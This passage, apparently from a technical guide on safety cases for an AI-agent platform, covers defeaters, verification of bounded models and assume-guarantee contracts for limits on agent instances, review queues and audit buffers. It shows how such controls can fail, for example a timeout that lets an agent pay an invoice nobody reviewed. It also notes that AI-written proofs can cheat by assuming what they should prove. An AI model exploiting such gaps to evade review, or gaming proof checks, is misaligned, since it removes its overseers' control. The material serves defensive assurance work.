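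A better reason for elimination is that it counters confirmation bias, the tendency to notice what supports a view one already holds. Bloomfield and colleagues accept this, and cite reports of success with the method on real systems, including the machine protection system of CERN's Large Hadron Collider. They still prefer a positive argument tested with defeaters. They quote their colleague Shankar's view that an assurance argument is "a brief, not a debate", but recognise that reviewers may want to see which objections the developers considered. Their software can show the defeaters to readers who want them and hide them from those who don't.

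For A1, a positive argument is easier than an eliminative one if the design has a single point of control. Suppose the gateway issues eight passes, ties each to one process, and accepts actions only from a process with a pass. A1 counts only processes that can send actions to the gateway, so at most eight can count, however they started. The operator doesn't have to list every way of starting an agent, and the remaining doubts concern the passes, such as whether a process can copy one. Without a single point of control, neither argument is easier, because the positive one needs a side-claim that the quota covers every route and the eliminative one needs a complete list of those routes.

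An eliminative argument establishes A1 only if that list is complete. Otherwise, the platform may exceed 8 in a way that nobody listed, even if the operator refutes every listed way. Goodenough and colleagues think such a list is never complete, just as a hazard analysis never finds every hazard, and they settle for finding as many doubts as is reasonable and practicable. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group advises following a systematic process to its end and using expert judgement.

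Bloomfield and Rushby also require the author to justify a side-claim that the listed doubts are all the relevant ones. In an example where they were unsure of this, they added an unsupported claim called "other doubts". They suggest that a separate team build a countercase, an argument that the claim is false. A countercase needs only one strong defeater to succeed. For A1, the team would try to get a ninth instance running by any means it could find.

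An "other doubts" entry is an honest record, but it leaves the top claim unsupported while it is open. An operator who wants to deploy will eventually have to accept it as a residual risk. The written reason for accepting it should include who searched for further doubts, for how long and by what methods, so that a reviewer can judge whether they looked hard enough.

### Where to look for doubts

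A checklist can make the search less dependent on one person's imagination. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, searched papers from 2004 to 2024 for published safety arguments that included defeaters. With some of the team's own work on small drones, this gave them six arguments from ten papers. Two of the authors classified the defeaters independently and then agreed on seven categories. The examples here apply the categories to A1:

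| Category | A possible doubt about A1 |
|---|---|
| Logical fallacies | The case argues that no ninth instance can start because none has started in three months |
| Contextual | An administrator has set the quota on the wrong part of the cluster |
| Evidence validity | The engineers tested the quota only when traffic was low |
| Requirements engineering | The entry for A1 doesn't say whether a paused instance counts as running |
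| Structural | The quota and the process counter run in the same service, so one fault disables both |
| Adversarial | Somebody with a stolen password raises the quota |
| Uncertainty | Nobody knows what the platform does when it loses contact with a machine that is running agents |

The authors tried the taxonomy on their own safety case for a system that authorises drone flights, and left tests with users to later work. The study covers only six arguments, all about physical systems controlled by software, so it doesn't show that seven categories are enough for a platform that starts and stops AI agents. The categories also overlap, as the authors say, so the list is more useful for prompting questions than for classifying the answers. For example, D1 is a contextual problem if somebody set up the updater wrongly, but a requirements problem if nobody specified what an update may do.

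The authors warn that predefined categories may make people less inventive. Asking a large language model is one way to get suggestions from outside the list. Gohar and colleagues cite two 2024 trials, one of them their own, in which people worked with the models and judged the results. They call the approach promising but report that the models covered only certain types of defeater and tended to make things up. Models have improved greatly since then, so these trials are a poor guide to what current ones would miss.

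Even a model that finds good defeaters creates work under the Assurance 2.0 rules, because every doubt in the case leaves its target unsupported until somebody investigates it. A model could produce a hundred doubts about A1 in a minute and block the case for weeks. The operator could collect the suggestions in a separate list and enter in the case only those that an engineer finds credible. The list should also record why the engineer rejected the others, because a wrongly rejected suggestion would not appear in the case.

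### A card for a doubt about A2

In *Defeater Cards* (June 2026), Gohar, Hunter and colleagues propose a standard form for recording a defeater. They reviewed 46 papers, mostly on safety cases but some on documenting AI and software, and derived 16 criteria. These include recording how someone found the defeater, what the contributors know about the subject, and what should prompt a reassessment. The form groups its fields under six questions: what, why, who, when, where and how.

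Cards have been filled in for two case studies, a drone's system for avoiding other aircraft and a logic circuit made of DNA. Twelve more cards, from seven systems, have also been published. No user study has been run yet, so there is no evidence that the cards help reviewers find more faults or work faster. In the drone example, the challenged claim is numbered G1.2 in the article's text but C3.2 on the card, where it is also worded slightly differently. Software that copies the number and wording from the safety case would prevent such errors.

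For the worked example, suppose that the reviewer is a program that takes requests from the queue ten at a time. If it restarts before deciding on them, the queue takes all ten back. The operator's card might read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Metadata | D2; returned requests; contextual; version 1.0; 1 December 2026; open |
| What: affected claim | A2, "At most 64 review requests wait at any time" |
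| What: description | The queue takes back ten requests without applying its limit. If new requests have already filled their places, 74 requests wait |
| What: source | An engineer noticed this in the manual for the queue software |
| Why: rationale | The test for A2 showed that the queue refuses a new 65th request, but returned requests do not go through that check |
| Why: underlying assumption | Agents can send ten new requests before the reviewer restarts |
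| Why: severity | The proof does not cover 74 waiting requests. The event needs a full queue and a restart together, and nobody has estimated how often that happens |
| Who | One platform engineer with experience of queues; nobody from the review team; no automated tool |
| When | In operation, at any restart of the reviewer while the queue is full |
| Where | The review queue and the reviewer program, in busy periods |
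| How: mitigation | Refuse new requests once 54 are waiting, which keeps ten places free for returned ones |
| How: reliability | Not yet known. The team will fill the queue, force a restart and count the waiting requests |
| How: limitations | The mitigation fails if somebody lets the reviewer take more than ten requests at a time |
| How: residual risk | None accepted so far |
| Comments | The head of the review team must approve any change to the number ten |

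D2 is what the Software Engineering Institute calls an undercutting defeater, because the test of the queue is accurate but covers only new requests. Under the Assurance 2.0 rules, A2 is unsupported until the team has made and tested the change. The "who" field also shows a gap, because the people who run the reviewer may know of other ways requests return to the queue.

A large set of cards can still mislead. Gohar and colleagues warn of "defeater hacking", in which authors leave out serious doubts or add trivial ones to make a case look robust. For example, an operator could write thirty cards about A2 and none about the unmeasured log behind A3. A reviewer should therefore read the existing cards and also check which claims have none.

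### Keeping track of open and closed doubts

A large case also needs a summary of its defeaters. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) includes one in a trial safety case, dated August 2026, for a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent. The summary is a table listing the category, target, description, status and severity of 18 defeaters. One is closed, with the status "superseded", because the claim it attacked was withdrawn and replaced. The table keeps the entry and identifies the new claim. The other 17 defeaters are unresolved.

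Barrett and colleagues say that an open defeater shows where a case needs more evidence or argument, and is not evidence that the case will fail. This is a sensible way to read a draft, and it encourages people to report doubts. But it adds no support to the affected claims, so an operator with an open defeater against A1 should not yet rely on the proof, even if open defeaters are normal in a draft.

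For a few entries, the severity column records whether more evidence could settle the doubt. For another, it lists the doubt as high for one branch of the argument and inapplicable to others. The operator could also rate D1 by branch, since it is serious for the argument from the proof but irrelevant to an argument about who may edit the permanent log.

The status column is harder to use, because unresolved entries have several labels, including "open", "open, acknowledged", "acknowledged, unresolved" and "addressed, unresolved". A reader cannot easily tell whether anyone is working on them. The operator could instead use four statuses: open, confirmed, refuted and accepted. Open and confirmed defeaters would both block the bound, but a confirmed one would also require a change to the system or the case. The operator should also add columns for an owner and a date, which the published table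 lacks, so that somebody is responsible for each open defeater.

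## What a proof about a bounded model shows

In the operator's safety case, a proof supports the claim that the rule on reviews holds in the finite model. How far the proof applies to the running system depends on what each limit in the model means and whether the model describes what happens when a queue is full.

### Why verified models are often finite

A model checker searches all the states of a model for one that breaks a stated property, and it traditionally works on a system of fixed size. *Decidability in Parameterized Verification*, by Bloem, Jacobs and colleagues, gives the example of setting the number of processes to 4 and checking that system for bugs.

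Fixing the size keeps the search manageable, because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of parallel components, as Jackson notes in *Alloy* (2019). Suppose each agent can be in one of four phases. Eight agents then have 4⁸, or 65,536, combinations of phases, and eighty have more than 10⁴⁸. If each of the queue's 64 places can hold a request from any of eight agents, a full queue has 8⁶⁴ possible contents, about 6 × 10⁵⁷. A modeller can cut this to about 1.3 billion by recording only how many requests each agent has waiting, but the model then loses their order.

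People can instead write a deductive proof, which can cover every size at once. According to *Model checking and abstraction to the aid of parameterized systems (a survey)*, writing one usually takes considerable time and expertise, whereas model checking is automatic but needs a finite and, in practice, rather small model.

### Why no tool can check every size

Two results from the 1980s show that a faster computer would not solve the problem in general. Both rely on the Turing machine, an idealised computer with a finite set of rules and an endless tape for memory. No program can decide, for every Turing machine, whether it will ever stop.

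In *On Communicating Finite-State Machines*, Brand and Zafiropulo (1983) considered finite processes that send messages through channels of unlimited capacity. They asked whether a given message can ever arrive while a process is in a given state. No program can answer this for every protocol, because a channel can serve as a Turing machine's tape. One process applies the machine's rules, taking a symbol from the front of one channel and sending a symbol on another. A second process returns whatever it receives, so the tape's contents circulate. If the machine needs more tape, the first process sends an extra symbol, which always fits because the channel is unlimited. When the machine stops, the first process sends a special message. A program that could always determine whether this message ever arrives could therefore determine whether any Turing machine stops, which no program can do.

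If every channel has a limit, the question is decidable, meaning a program can always answer it. It is also decidable for two processes with only one unlimited channel, but with three or more processes, one unlimited channel is enough to make it undecidable. Whether a channel stays below some limit is also undecidable in general. For A2, this means no tool can always determine whether an arbitrary protocol's queues stay below a limit, although Brand and Zafiropulo note that many practical protocols do have limits.

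Apt and Kozen proved a similar result in 1986 about the number of processes. They asked whether a property holds in every member of a family of systems, one for each number n. Each system is finite, so a model checker could in principle handle any one of them. Hague (2011) summarises the proof in *Parameterised Pushdown Systems with Non-Atomic Writes*. The nth system runs a given Turing machine for n steps, so the machine stops if and only if some system in the family reaches the stopped state. A tool that could check all such families could therefore again tell which machines stop, which no tool can do.

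Hague calls this example "somewhat pathological", because real families usually consist of copies of the same component. But the problem can still arise with copies. Bloem and colleagues describe the usual proof of this, in which n + 1 processes simulate n steps of a machine whose memory is two counters. One process controls the machine, and the other n together store the counters. They can hold values up to n, the most a counter can reach in n steps.

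These results show that no method works for every protocol. A proof about a particular protocol may still be easy, as it is for the operator's rule on reviews.

### Three meanings of 64, and a step limit

A modeller can use 64 as the point where exploration stops. Brand and Zafiropulo mention a validation method with an adjustable channel limit, h. A protocol that passes can handle every message that may arrive while the channels hold fewer than h messages. The real channels may hold more, but the method does not examine those states.

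The number can also be the capacity of the modelled queue. The model then includes a full queue and a step that handles the 65th request, such as a refusal. The proof covers overflow as long as the real queue has the same capacity and overflow policy.

Alternatively, the modeller can replace 64 with a parameter K and prove the property for every value of K. The operator can then change the capacity without a new proof, as long as the overflow policy stays the same.

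Unlike all of these, a step limit restricts the length of a run, whatever the size of the queue. In bounded model checking, the tool searches every run of up to k steps and reports either a fault or that no fault occurs within k steps. Sending a request takes at least one step, so a 50-step search never fills a queue of 64 places, even if the model describes the full queue correctly. Similarly, Hague notes that searches that limit how often control switches between processes find many bugs but are accurate only up to that limit. A report of "no errors, bound 64" is therefore ambiguous, because 64 could be the number of queue places or steps.

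### A full queue that the model leaves out

A small model shows how A2 can hide a fault. It follows one agent with one high-impact action to take. The agent is idle, waiting for a review, cleared by the gateway, or done. The model also stores n, the number of requests waiting from all agents, and r, which is true once the permanent log holds a review of this agent's action. At the start, the agent is idle, n is 0 and r is false. The reviewer approves every request, which keeps the model small.

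| Step | When it can happen | What changes | In the model | In the software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send | The agent is idle and n is below 64 | The agent waits; n rises by 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Review | The agent is waiting | r becomes true; the agent is cleared; n falls by 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Act | The agent is cleared | The agent is done | Yes | Yes |
| Other traffic | Another agent sends while n is below 64, or the reviewer takes another agent's request | n rises or falls by 1 | Yes | Yes |
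| Time out | The agent is idle and the queue has refused its request for 5 seconds | The agent is cleared; r stays false | No | Yes |

The property is that r is true whenever the agent is done. The model has 259 reachable states, and a checker that examines all of them finds no violation. The agent is done only after it sends, waits for the review and then acts, and the review makes r true.

Unlike the model, the software clears an action if the queue does not accept the request within 5 seconds, perhaps so that a broken queue would not stop all work. Suppose other agents fill the queue and our agent tries to send a 65th request. The gateway times out and clears the action, and the agent pays an invoice that nobody has reviewed. The property fails after two steps that the checker did not examine, because Send cannot happen in the model when n is 64.

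The model does reach states with 64 waiting requests, so a report that the checker covered a full queue would be true. It would also be misleading, because the checker didn't cover an attempt to send when the queue is full. The operator can find this gap by having the checker search for a run in which the queue turns a request away. If there is no such run, the proof doesn't cover refusals.

The condition "n is below 64" describes the software correctly if the real queue makes an agent wait until there is room, however long that takes, because an agent that cannot send stays idle. If the queue instead refuses the request and the agent may try again, the modeller can add a step that records the refusal and leaves the agent idle, and the property still holds. The same line in a model can mean that the queue makes agents wait or that nobody has considered what happens when it is full, so the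 safety case has to state which.

### Proofs that hold for every size

An inductive invariant is a statement that is true at the start and that every step preserves, so it is true in every reachable state. One for the small model is "if the agent is cleared or done, then r is true". The agent starts idle, so the statement holds at the start. Send leaves the agent waiting, Review makes r true, and other traffic changes neither the agent's phase nor r. Act requires the agent to be cleared, so r is already true. The property is the part of the invariant about agents that are done, so it holds too.

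The property alone would not work as the invariant, because it allows a state in which an agent is cleared but not yet done while r is false. Act would then produce a violation. That state is unreachable in the model, and the stronger statement excludes it. Much of the effort in deductive proofs goes into finding such statements.

This argument works for any capacity K, not just 64, so the operator no longer needs A2 to conclude that the rule holds in the model. But if the modeller has left out the timeout, a proof for every K has the same gap as a proof for 64. If the model included the timeout, the proof would fail at the timeout step, which clears an agent while r is false.

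Removing the limit on instances as well requires an invariant about every agent: "for every agent i, if i is cleared or done, then the log holds a review of i's action". Cheng and Farzan (2026), in *Symmetric Proofs of Parameterized Programs*, present a proof system for programs with any number of components, including components with unlimited data. The system reuses an argument wherever the surroundings of two components look alike. They prove that, under certain conditions, the system is as powerful as a class of invariants of this "for every" form.

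Attempting such a proof could also reveal the fault in which the ninth instance shares a row of the approval table with the first. The proof would need the statement that no two agents share a row, which is true for up to eight agents and false for nine. The attempt can reveal the fault only if the model includes the rule that assigns agents to rows. If the model gave each agent its own row instead, the fault would not appear, however many agents it included.

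A cutoff theorem takes another route. It shows that if a property holds for all sizes up to some number, it holds for every size, so a model checker can finish the job. Emerson and Namjoshi proved the best-known example for token rings, in which identical processes sit in a circle and pass a single token in one direction. Jacobs and Bloem (2014), in *Parameterized Synthesis*, restate how large a ring one has to check:

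| What the property is about | Check rings of up to |
|---|---|
| Each process alone | 2 processes |
| Each process and the next one in the ring | 3 processes |
| Any two processes | 4 processes |
| Each process, the next one and any other | 5 processes |

The property "no two processes write to the file at once" is about pairs of processes, so checking rings of up to four processes proves it for a ring of four thousand. The other processes in the ring affect a pair only by delaying the token. The length of that delay doesn't matter, because the theorem requires every process to pass the token on eventually and excludes properties about the very next step.

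These conditions are strict. Aminof, Jacobs and colleagues (2013) point out in *Parameterized Model Checking of Token-Passing Systems* that the token in Emerson and Namjoshi's theorem carries no message. If it can carry even one bit, the problem is undecidable and no general cutoff exists. Aminof and colleagues proved that the same is true of two-way rings if processes can choose which way to send the token and from which side to receive it.

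The operator can't use the number 5 because review requests carry information about the action and the agents are not in a ring. Bloem and colleagues also exclude systems in which a process leaves a message in a buffer and carries on, which is how the review queue works.

A cutoff can also be larger than the number of agents in the model. Bloem and colleagues report a cutoff of 2Q + 1 for certain systems whose processes have Q phases and may proceed only when all the others are in permitted phases. With four phases, as in the small model, the cutoff would be 9, so checking up to eight agents would not be enough to cover every size.

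### The small-scope hypothesis

Engineers who have no cutoff theorem often rely on the small-scope hypothesis. Oetsch, Prischink and colleagues (2012), in *On the Small-Scope Hypothesis for Testing Answer-Set Programs*, state it as the claim that testing a program on all inputs up to some small size finds a high proportion of its errors. Momtahan, in *Towards A Small Model Theorem for Alloy*, contrasts it with a theorem that gives a threshold size. Under such a theorem, finding no counterexample at the threshold proves that none exists at all, whereas under the hypothesis, finding none at a small size only makes a larger one less likely.

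There is good evidence that checking a bounded model is a useful way to find bugs. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) examined 198 randomly selected failures that users had reported in five distributed data systems, including Cassandra and Redis. Three or fewer machines were enough to reproduce almost all of them, as Hochstein (2014) notes in a review of the study.

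Oetsch and colleagues tested the hypothesis by introducing small faults into programs written as logical rules. They ran each faulty version on every input up to a given size and compared its output with the original's. A rather small size was often enough to catch all the faulty versions. Other researchers had already used the same method to evaluate the hypothesis on Java programs.

The same paper shows why the hypothesis can't become a general theorem. Even for a simple class of logic programs, no algorithm can always decide whether passing every test of size n implies that the program is correct.

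Some faults appear only in large systems. In a distributed database, the work of assigning data to machines can grow with the cube of the number of machines, so ten times as many machines can mean a thousand times as much work. In a cluster of more than a hundred, this can delay machines so much that others treat them as dead, a problem that a test with three machines would not show.

Yuan and colleagues counted machines rather than agents or queue entries, and they studied failures that users had noticed and reported. Their evidence supports using small models to look for faults, but not the claim that no faults exist with more than eight agents.

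The faults in the worked example also depend on fixed numbers in the design. The timeout occurs only with a 65th request and the shared row only with a ninth instance, so a small test finds neither if it keeps the queue at 64 places and the table at eight rows. If the modeller reduces the queue to two places and includes the timeout, a third request reveals the first fault. If the table has two rows, a third instance reveals the second. Anyone who relies on the hypothesis should therefore reduce the capacities along with the load.

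### AI-written proofs

Proofs that cover every size have been rare partly because they take so much skilled work, and AI is reducing the amount of work needed. *KVerus* (2026) describes a system in which language models write proofs for Rust programs. The system uses Verus, a verifier that translates a program and its specification into logical formulas, which a solver checks using hints from the proof's author. As *Can LLMs Reason Like Automated Theorem Provers for Rust Verification?* (2026) explains, such a proof shows that the program meets its specification for all possible inputs. A proof about a queue can therefore leave the queue's capacity unspecified.

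KVerus wrote 1,387 lines of proof for CortenMM, the memory manager of the Asterinas operating system. These lines made up 21.0% of the proof code and verified 23 previously unverified functions. On benchmarks drawn from whole software projects, KVerus succeeded on 51.0% of the tasks. These figures date from May 2026, and newer models probably do better.

A reviewer doesn't have to trust the model that wrote a proof. *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (2025) describes an AI system that writes proofs for the proof assistant Rocq, whose small trusted core rejects any step that breaks its rules. But a proof can pass a checker and still be worthless if it assumes what it should prove. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025) gave its AI agents a separate tool that checks Verus proofs for cheating. The safety case should cite the result of such a check, and a person should read the specification, because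 a proof of the wrong property also passes.

The operator's system is concurrent, meaning that several processes run at once, and this is the harder case. *VerusWeave* (2026), a benchmark published in November, responds to the limited coverage of concurrency in earlier Verus benchmarks. It describes AI agents' ability to repair proofs about concurrent programs as underexplored. There is therefore less evidence about AI-written proofs for systems like the operator's than for ordinary functions.

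Proofs that are easier to produce could still make some fixed bounds unnecessary. If the operator proves the rule for any number of agents, that argument no longer needs A1, though A1 may still be needed elsewhere, for example in a calculation of how long the queue gets. A2 and A3 would still be needed in a different form, because the real queue and buffer have limits. A proof for every capacity has to cover what happens when they are full, and it applies to the running system only if the infrastructure behaves as the proof assumes. The operator would then have to support a claim about overflow behaviour, which can be easier than showing that overflow never happens.

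### What to cite from a verification run

A safety case that cites only "verified with a model checker" leaves the reviewer unable to tell which of these situations applies. For the small model, corrected to include refusals, the operator could attach this record to the goal that the rule holds in the model:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Property | Whenever the agent is done, the log holds a review of its action |
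| Model version | Revision 14, with a digital fingerprint of the file, so that a later edit shows |
| Bounds | One agent in detail, with the others represented only by their traffic; queue capacity of 64, including the full queue; no step limit |
| Overflow policy | The queue refuses a 65th request and the agent stays idle; no timeout clears an action |
| Left out | Rejected requests, the audit buffer, and how the gateway stores approvals |
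| Tool | Name, version and settings of the checker; it examined every reachable state and found no violation |

This run cannot replace the operator's larger proof. As the line on what the model leaves out shows, the run does not test whether two agents can share an approval, and it provides no evidence about A3. For a deductive proof, the record should also list every statement the proof assumes, and the bounds line should identify which numbers are parameters.

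The operator can also use the record to tell when to run the check again. Raising the queue's capacity from 64 to 100 requires a new run, unless a proof already covers every capacity. Adding a timeout requires new work even if such a proof exists and every number stays the same.

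## Contracts between the verified model and the infrastructure

The operator can rely on the proof only if A1, A2 and A3 hold. The enforcing infrastructure (the schedulers, quotas, queues and gateways that keep the running system within its bounds) has to make them true. Different teams usually build the model and the infrastructure, so each team needs to know exactly what it can expect from the other. They can record this in an assume-guarantee contract.

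### What a contract requires

An assume-guarantee contract is a pair (A, G), where A describes the surroundings a component needs and G describes what it delivers in them. A component meets the contract if all its behaviours under A satisfy G. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, write this as ⟦M⟧ ⊆ G ∪ Ā, where ⟦M⟧ is the set of behaviours of component M and Ā is the set of behaviours in which the assumption fails. If the assumption is that at most eight instances run, a run with nine belongs to Ā and so doesn't violate the contract.

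Under this definition, every component meets the contract if nothing can satisfy the assumption. Suppose an engineer concerned about availability adds "at least 10 instances run" to the model's assumptions, which already include a limit of 8. No deployment can satisfy both, so any property of the model could be proved and the proof would be useless. Xiao and colleagues call a contract compatible if some surroundings can satisfy its assumption, and the operator should check compatibility first.

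The basic rule for combining two components is:

> If M₁ combined with A satisfies P, and A allows every behaviour of M₂, then M₁ combined with M₂ satisfies P.

In the worked example, M₁ is the agents and the gateway, M₂ is the infrastructure, A is A1 to A3 together, and P is the rule on reviews. *Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (2022) proves the assume-guarantee rule for communicating programs by contradiction. Suppose M₁ and M₂ together could produce a run that breaks P. A allows M₂'s part of that run, so M₁ could produce the same bad run with A, which the first condition excludes. The assume-guarantee rule is also complete: if the combined system satisfies P, a suitable A always exists, because M₂ itself can be used as A. Using M₂ saves no work, however, so the skill is in finding an A that is much simpler, as the three numbers in this example are much simpler than a cloud platform.

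These ideas date from the early 1980s. In 1981, Misra and Chandy published a theorem for combining processes that exchange messages. Abadi and Lamport (1995), in *Conjoining Specifications*, knew of no earlier such theorem that allows components to rely on each other. Jones described specifications made of an assumption and a guarantee in 1983. Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007) described each component by a set of contracts that may cover different aspects of it, and Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2018), in *Contracts for System Design*, gave the theory a unified treatment.

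One contract refines another if it assumes no more and guarantees no less. If the platform team lowers its limit from 8 instances to 6, the new contract refines the old one and the proof still applies. If a new version of the platform keeps the limit of 8 but works only while every machine stays in contact, it assumes more, and the team has to show that the machines do stay in contact.

Composition joins several contracts into one. Abadi and Lamport's theorem requires, roughly, that the components' guarantees and what the outside world provides together imply each component's assumption and the overall guarantee. They apply it to two N-place queues in a row, which behave as one queue of 2N + 1 places because one more item can be in transit between them. An operator who replaced the review queue with two 32-place queues could therefore have 65 requests waiting, which would make A2 false even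 though neither queue had exceeded its limit.

In Abadi and Lamport's style of specification, the queue proof also needs the condition that no two components change their outputs in the same step. The operator needs a similar condition for A1 if the platform has two schedulers. Each may start an agent only when fewer than 8 are running, but both could read a count of 7 at the same moment and each start another, bringing the total to 9.

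### Who has to show what

The operator's contracts form a chain, in which one team's assumption is another team's guarantee:

| Part | Assumes | Has to show | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified model | A1, A2 and A3 hold at every moment | No high-impact action comes before its recorded review | Author of the proof |
| Agent software and gateway | The platform runs the approved version | The software behaves as the model describes, including when the queue is full | Head of the gateway team |
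| Platform | Agents cannot change their quotas or start processes by another route | A1: at most 8 agent processes run | Head of the platform team |
| Review queue | A1 holds, and the reviewer takes at most ten requests at a time | A2: at most 64 requests wait | Head of the review team |
| Audit buffer | A1 holds, and the log removes records at a stated minimum rate | A3: no record finds the buffer full | Head of the logging team |
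| Access control | Administrators keep their passwords secret | Agents cannot change quotas or start processes by another route | Head of security |

The proof's author can finish without knowing which platform the company will use, and the platform team doesn't need to understand the proof. The table also shows what remains open. The logging team cannot yet deliver A3 because nobody has measured the log's rate. Nobody can prove that administrators keep their passwords secret, so that assumption will need other support or an explicit decision to accept the risk.

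Some of the infrastructure belongs to a hosting company. *Contract Theories*, a 2015 talk by Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, presents technical contracts as a complement to the legal contracts between a manufacturer and its suppliers. The operator's legal agreement with the hosting company may provide a refund for downtime but not specify how many copies of an agent can run during an upgrade. A technical contract would have to specify that number.

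Lamport doubts the value of this kind of reasoning, and subtitled a later paper, *Composition*, "A Way to Make Proofs Harder". In 1995, Abadi and Lamport reported that they had applied their composition theorem only to toy examples. They thought a component didn't need a general contract if its specification was used to verify only one system. An operator with one small system and one team could reasonably analyse everything together. Contracts are worth the effort when a supplier can change a component without telling the proof's author, which is normal for agents on a hosted platform.

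### When each side relies on the other

The chain in the table runs in one direction, but real dependencies can be circular. Suppose the review queue issues a ticket for each free place, and an agent without a ticket has to wait. The queue stays within 64 requests only if agents wait. The software library that makes them wait is reliable only while the queue stays within that limit, because an overfull queue may send garbled signals. The arguments for the queue and the agents therefore rely on each other.

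The basic rule can't handle this because it treats the two components differently and does not support circular reasoning, as *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) notes. *A Logical View of Composition* describes a shortcut that is unsound in general, which is to conclude that two components together guarantee M₁ and M₂ because one guarantees M₁ if M₂ holds and the other guarantees M₂ if M₁ holds. If the agents flood the queue and it overflows, both conditional statements are still true, because each has a false condition.

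Induction over time removes the circle. Call the claim that at most 64 requests wait Q, and the claim that no agent sends a request without a ticket W. Suppose a request always arrives one step after an agent sends it. The two contracts are then:

- Queue: if W has held up to step n, Q holds up to step n + 1. Any request that arrives at step n + 1 left its agent earlier, so it had a ticket, and the queue never issues more tickets than it has places for.
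- Agents: if Q has held up to step n, W holds up to step n + 1. The queue's signals were correct up to step n, and the library takes a step to react to a wrong one.

At step 0 the queue is empty and no agent has sent anything, so Q and W both hold. If both have held up to some step, each side's assumption has been met, so its contract ensures that it keeps its guarantee at the next step. Q and W therefore hold at every step.

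Abadi and Lamport had earlier written such specifications as plain conditionals, but later required the guarantee to stay true at least one step longer than the assumption. The extra step is essential. If a request could reach the queue the instant an agent sent it, Q and W could fail together, with neither side failing first.

The worked example contains another circular dependency of this kind. Changing a quota changes a live system, so it is a high-impact action and needs a review. The platform can keep A1 true only if no agent raises its quota without a review, and the proof that no agent does so assumes A1. Induction works here too, provided that A1 holds through the next step whenever the review rule has held so far, and the review rule holds through the next step whenever A1 has held so far. The reviewer must also reject requests to raise the limit, since a reviewed increase would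 break A1 too.

There are other ways to break a circle. Bloomfield and Rushby compromised by putting the claims in a fixed order. *Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* (2022), which concerns computer networks, avoids choosing an order by including the time explicitly in each component's assumptions. For the queue, the simplest remedy is to have it refuse any request beyond its limit, so that its guarantee no longer depends on what the agents do.

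### Why "eventually" is different

The induction works because Q and W are safety properties, meaning that any violation happens at some definite moment. A liveness property requires something to happen eventually, with no deadline, so it has no moment at which it first fails. Abadi and Lamport show the difference with two variables, c and d, both 0 at the start. One process keeps copying d into c, and the other keeps copying c into d. Each process keeps its variable at 0 if the other does, and both variables stay at 0. Each process would also eventually set its variable to 1 if the other did, but neither ever does.

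The operator could run into this with "every request eventually gets a decision". Suppose the reviewer decides on a payment only after the agent has attached the invoice, but the agent attaches it only after the decision, because its software treats the invoice as part of the payment. It is true that each will eventually act if the other eventually does, yet both wait forever. The rule on reviews still holds, since no payment ever goes out.

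Some methods do cover liveness. *Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information* (2015) reports that Pnueli used well-founded induction, in which each promise depends only on promises lower in an order with no infinite descending chains. It credits Stark with a rule for non-circular liveness properties and McMillan with one for circular reasoning about liveness. Tsay gave composition rules that allow liveness properties in assumptions.

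Deadlines are usually easier for an operator. "The reviewer decides within 20 seconds" is a safety property, because it fails at a definite moment. Suppose the reviewer promises this as long as no invoice is more than 5 seconds late, and the agent promises to attach the invoice within 5 seconds as long as no decision is overdue. In the deadlock, the invoice becomes late after 5 seconds, before the decision is overdue. The agent has therefore broken its contract, and its developers would discover this when they tried to prove that the agent meets the contract.

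### Showing the split in GSN and CAE

GSN lets authors divide an argument into modules, which different teams can maintain. An away goal repeats a goal from another module word for word and names that module. Authors may not place support beneath an away goal, because the support belongs in the goal's original module. They may do so only in a contract module, which connects a goal that needs support in one module to goals that provide it in others.

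The operator could put the argument from the proof in a module called Review and the argument about the platform in one called Limits. In Review, A1 is a goal marked with the symbol for "to be supported by contract". In Limits, the platform team makes its own goal about instances public. The contract module shows both as away goals, with A1 at the top and the platform team's goal beneath it, and includes a justification for why the lower goal is enough to support A1.

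For such a connection, the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group recommends checking that the goals match, their contexts are consistent, every cross-referenced element exists, and the support is sufficient. In its example of inconsistent contexts, a property must hold seven days a week, but the supporting argument covers only Monday to Friday. The contract is then invalid even if the weekday evidence is excellent. A goal's context includes whatever it inherits from higher up in its module, so each team has to publish the inherited context with the goal.

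A first attempt at the operator's contract might fail these checks for all three bounds:

| Review needs | Limits offers | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| A1: at most 8 agent processes run at every moment, including upgrades | At most 8 containers run, in the context "outside upgrades" | A container may hold nine processes, and upgrades are missing |
| A2: at most 64 requests wait | The queue refuses new requests when 64 are waiting | Requests that the reviewer returns can still exceed 64 |
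| A3: the buffer has room for 10,000 records, and no record finds it full | The buffer has room for 10,000 records | Having room for 10,000 does not prevent the buffer from filling |

The numbers 8, 64 and 10,000 appear on both sides, so a reader who compared only the numbers would see no problem. The contract module is useful because it requires somebody to compare the full sentences.

Two modules may support each other as long as no goal ends up supporting itself, so the operator can't draw Q beneath W and W beneath Q. The operator can instead draw the induction as a goal, "Q and W hold at every step", with a strategy, "Argument by induction over steps", beneath it. The three goals under the strategy are that both claims hold at step 0, that the queue meets its contract, and that the agents meet theirs. The two contracts are conditional statements that the teams can prove separately, so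 the diagram contains no circle.

In CAE, the operator can link subcases by ending the branch for A1 with a reference to the platform team's completed subcase. At the link, the author should repeat the subcase's top claim in full and add a side-claim that the subcase's assumptions hold in this deployment. Without the side-claim, the assumption that agents cannot change their quotas would appear only in the platform team's document. The link for A3 has to stay open until its subcase is finished.

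### Three contract systems for AI agents

Three works from 2026 apply contracts to AI agents while they run. Ye and Tan, in *Agent Contracts*, concentrate on budgets. Their contracts combine a description of the task with limits on resources and time, criteria for success and conditions for stopping. An agent may pass parts of its budget to other agents, but the parts may not add up to more than the whole. Ye and Tan call this a conservation law and tested the framework in four experiments:

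| Experiment | Size | Result with contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and reviewing code | 70 problems | 90% fewer tokens; success fell from 60.0% to 52.9% |
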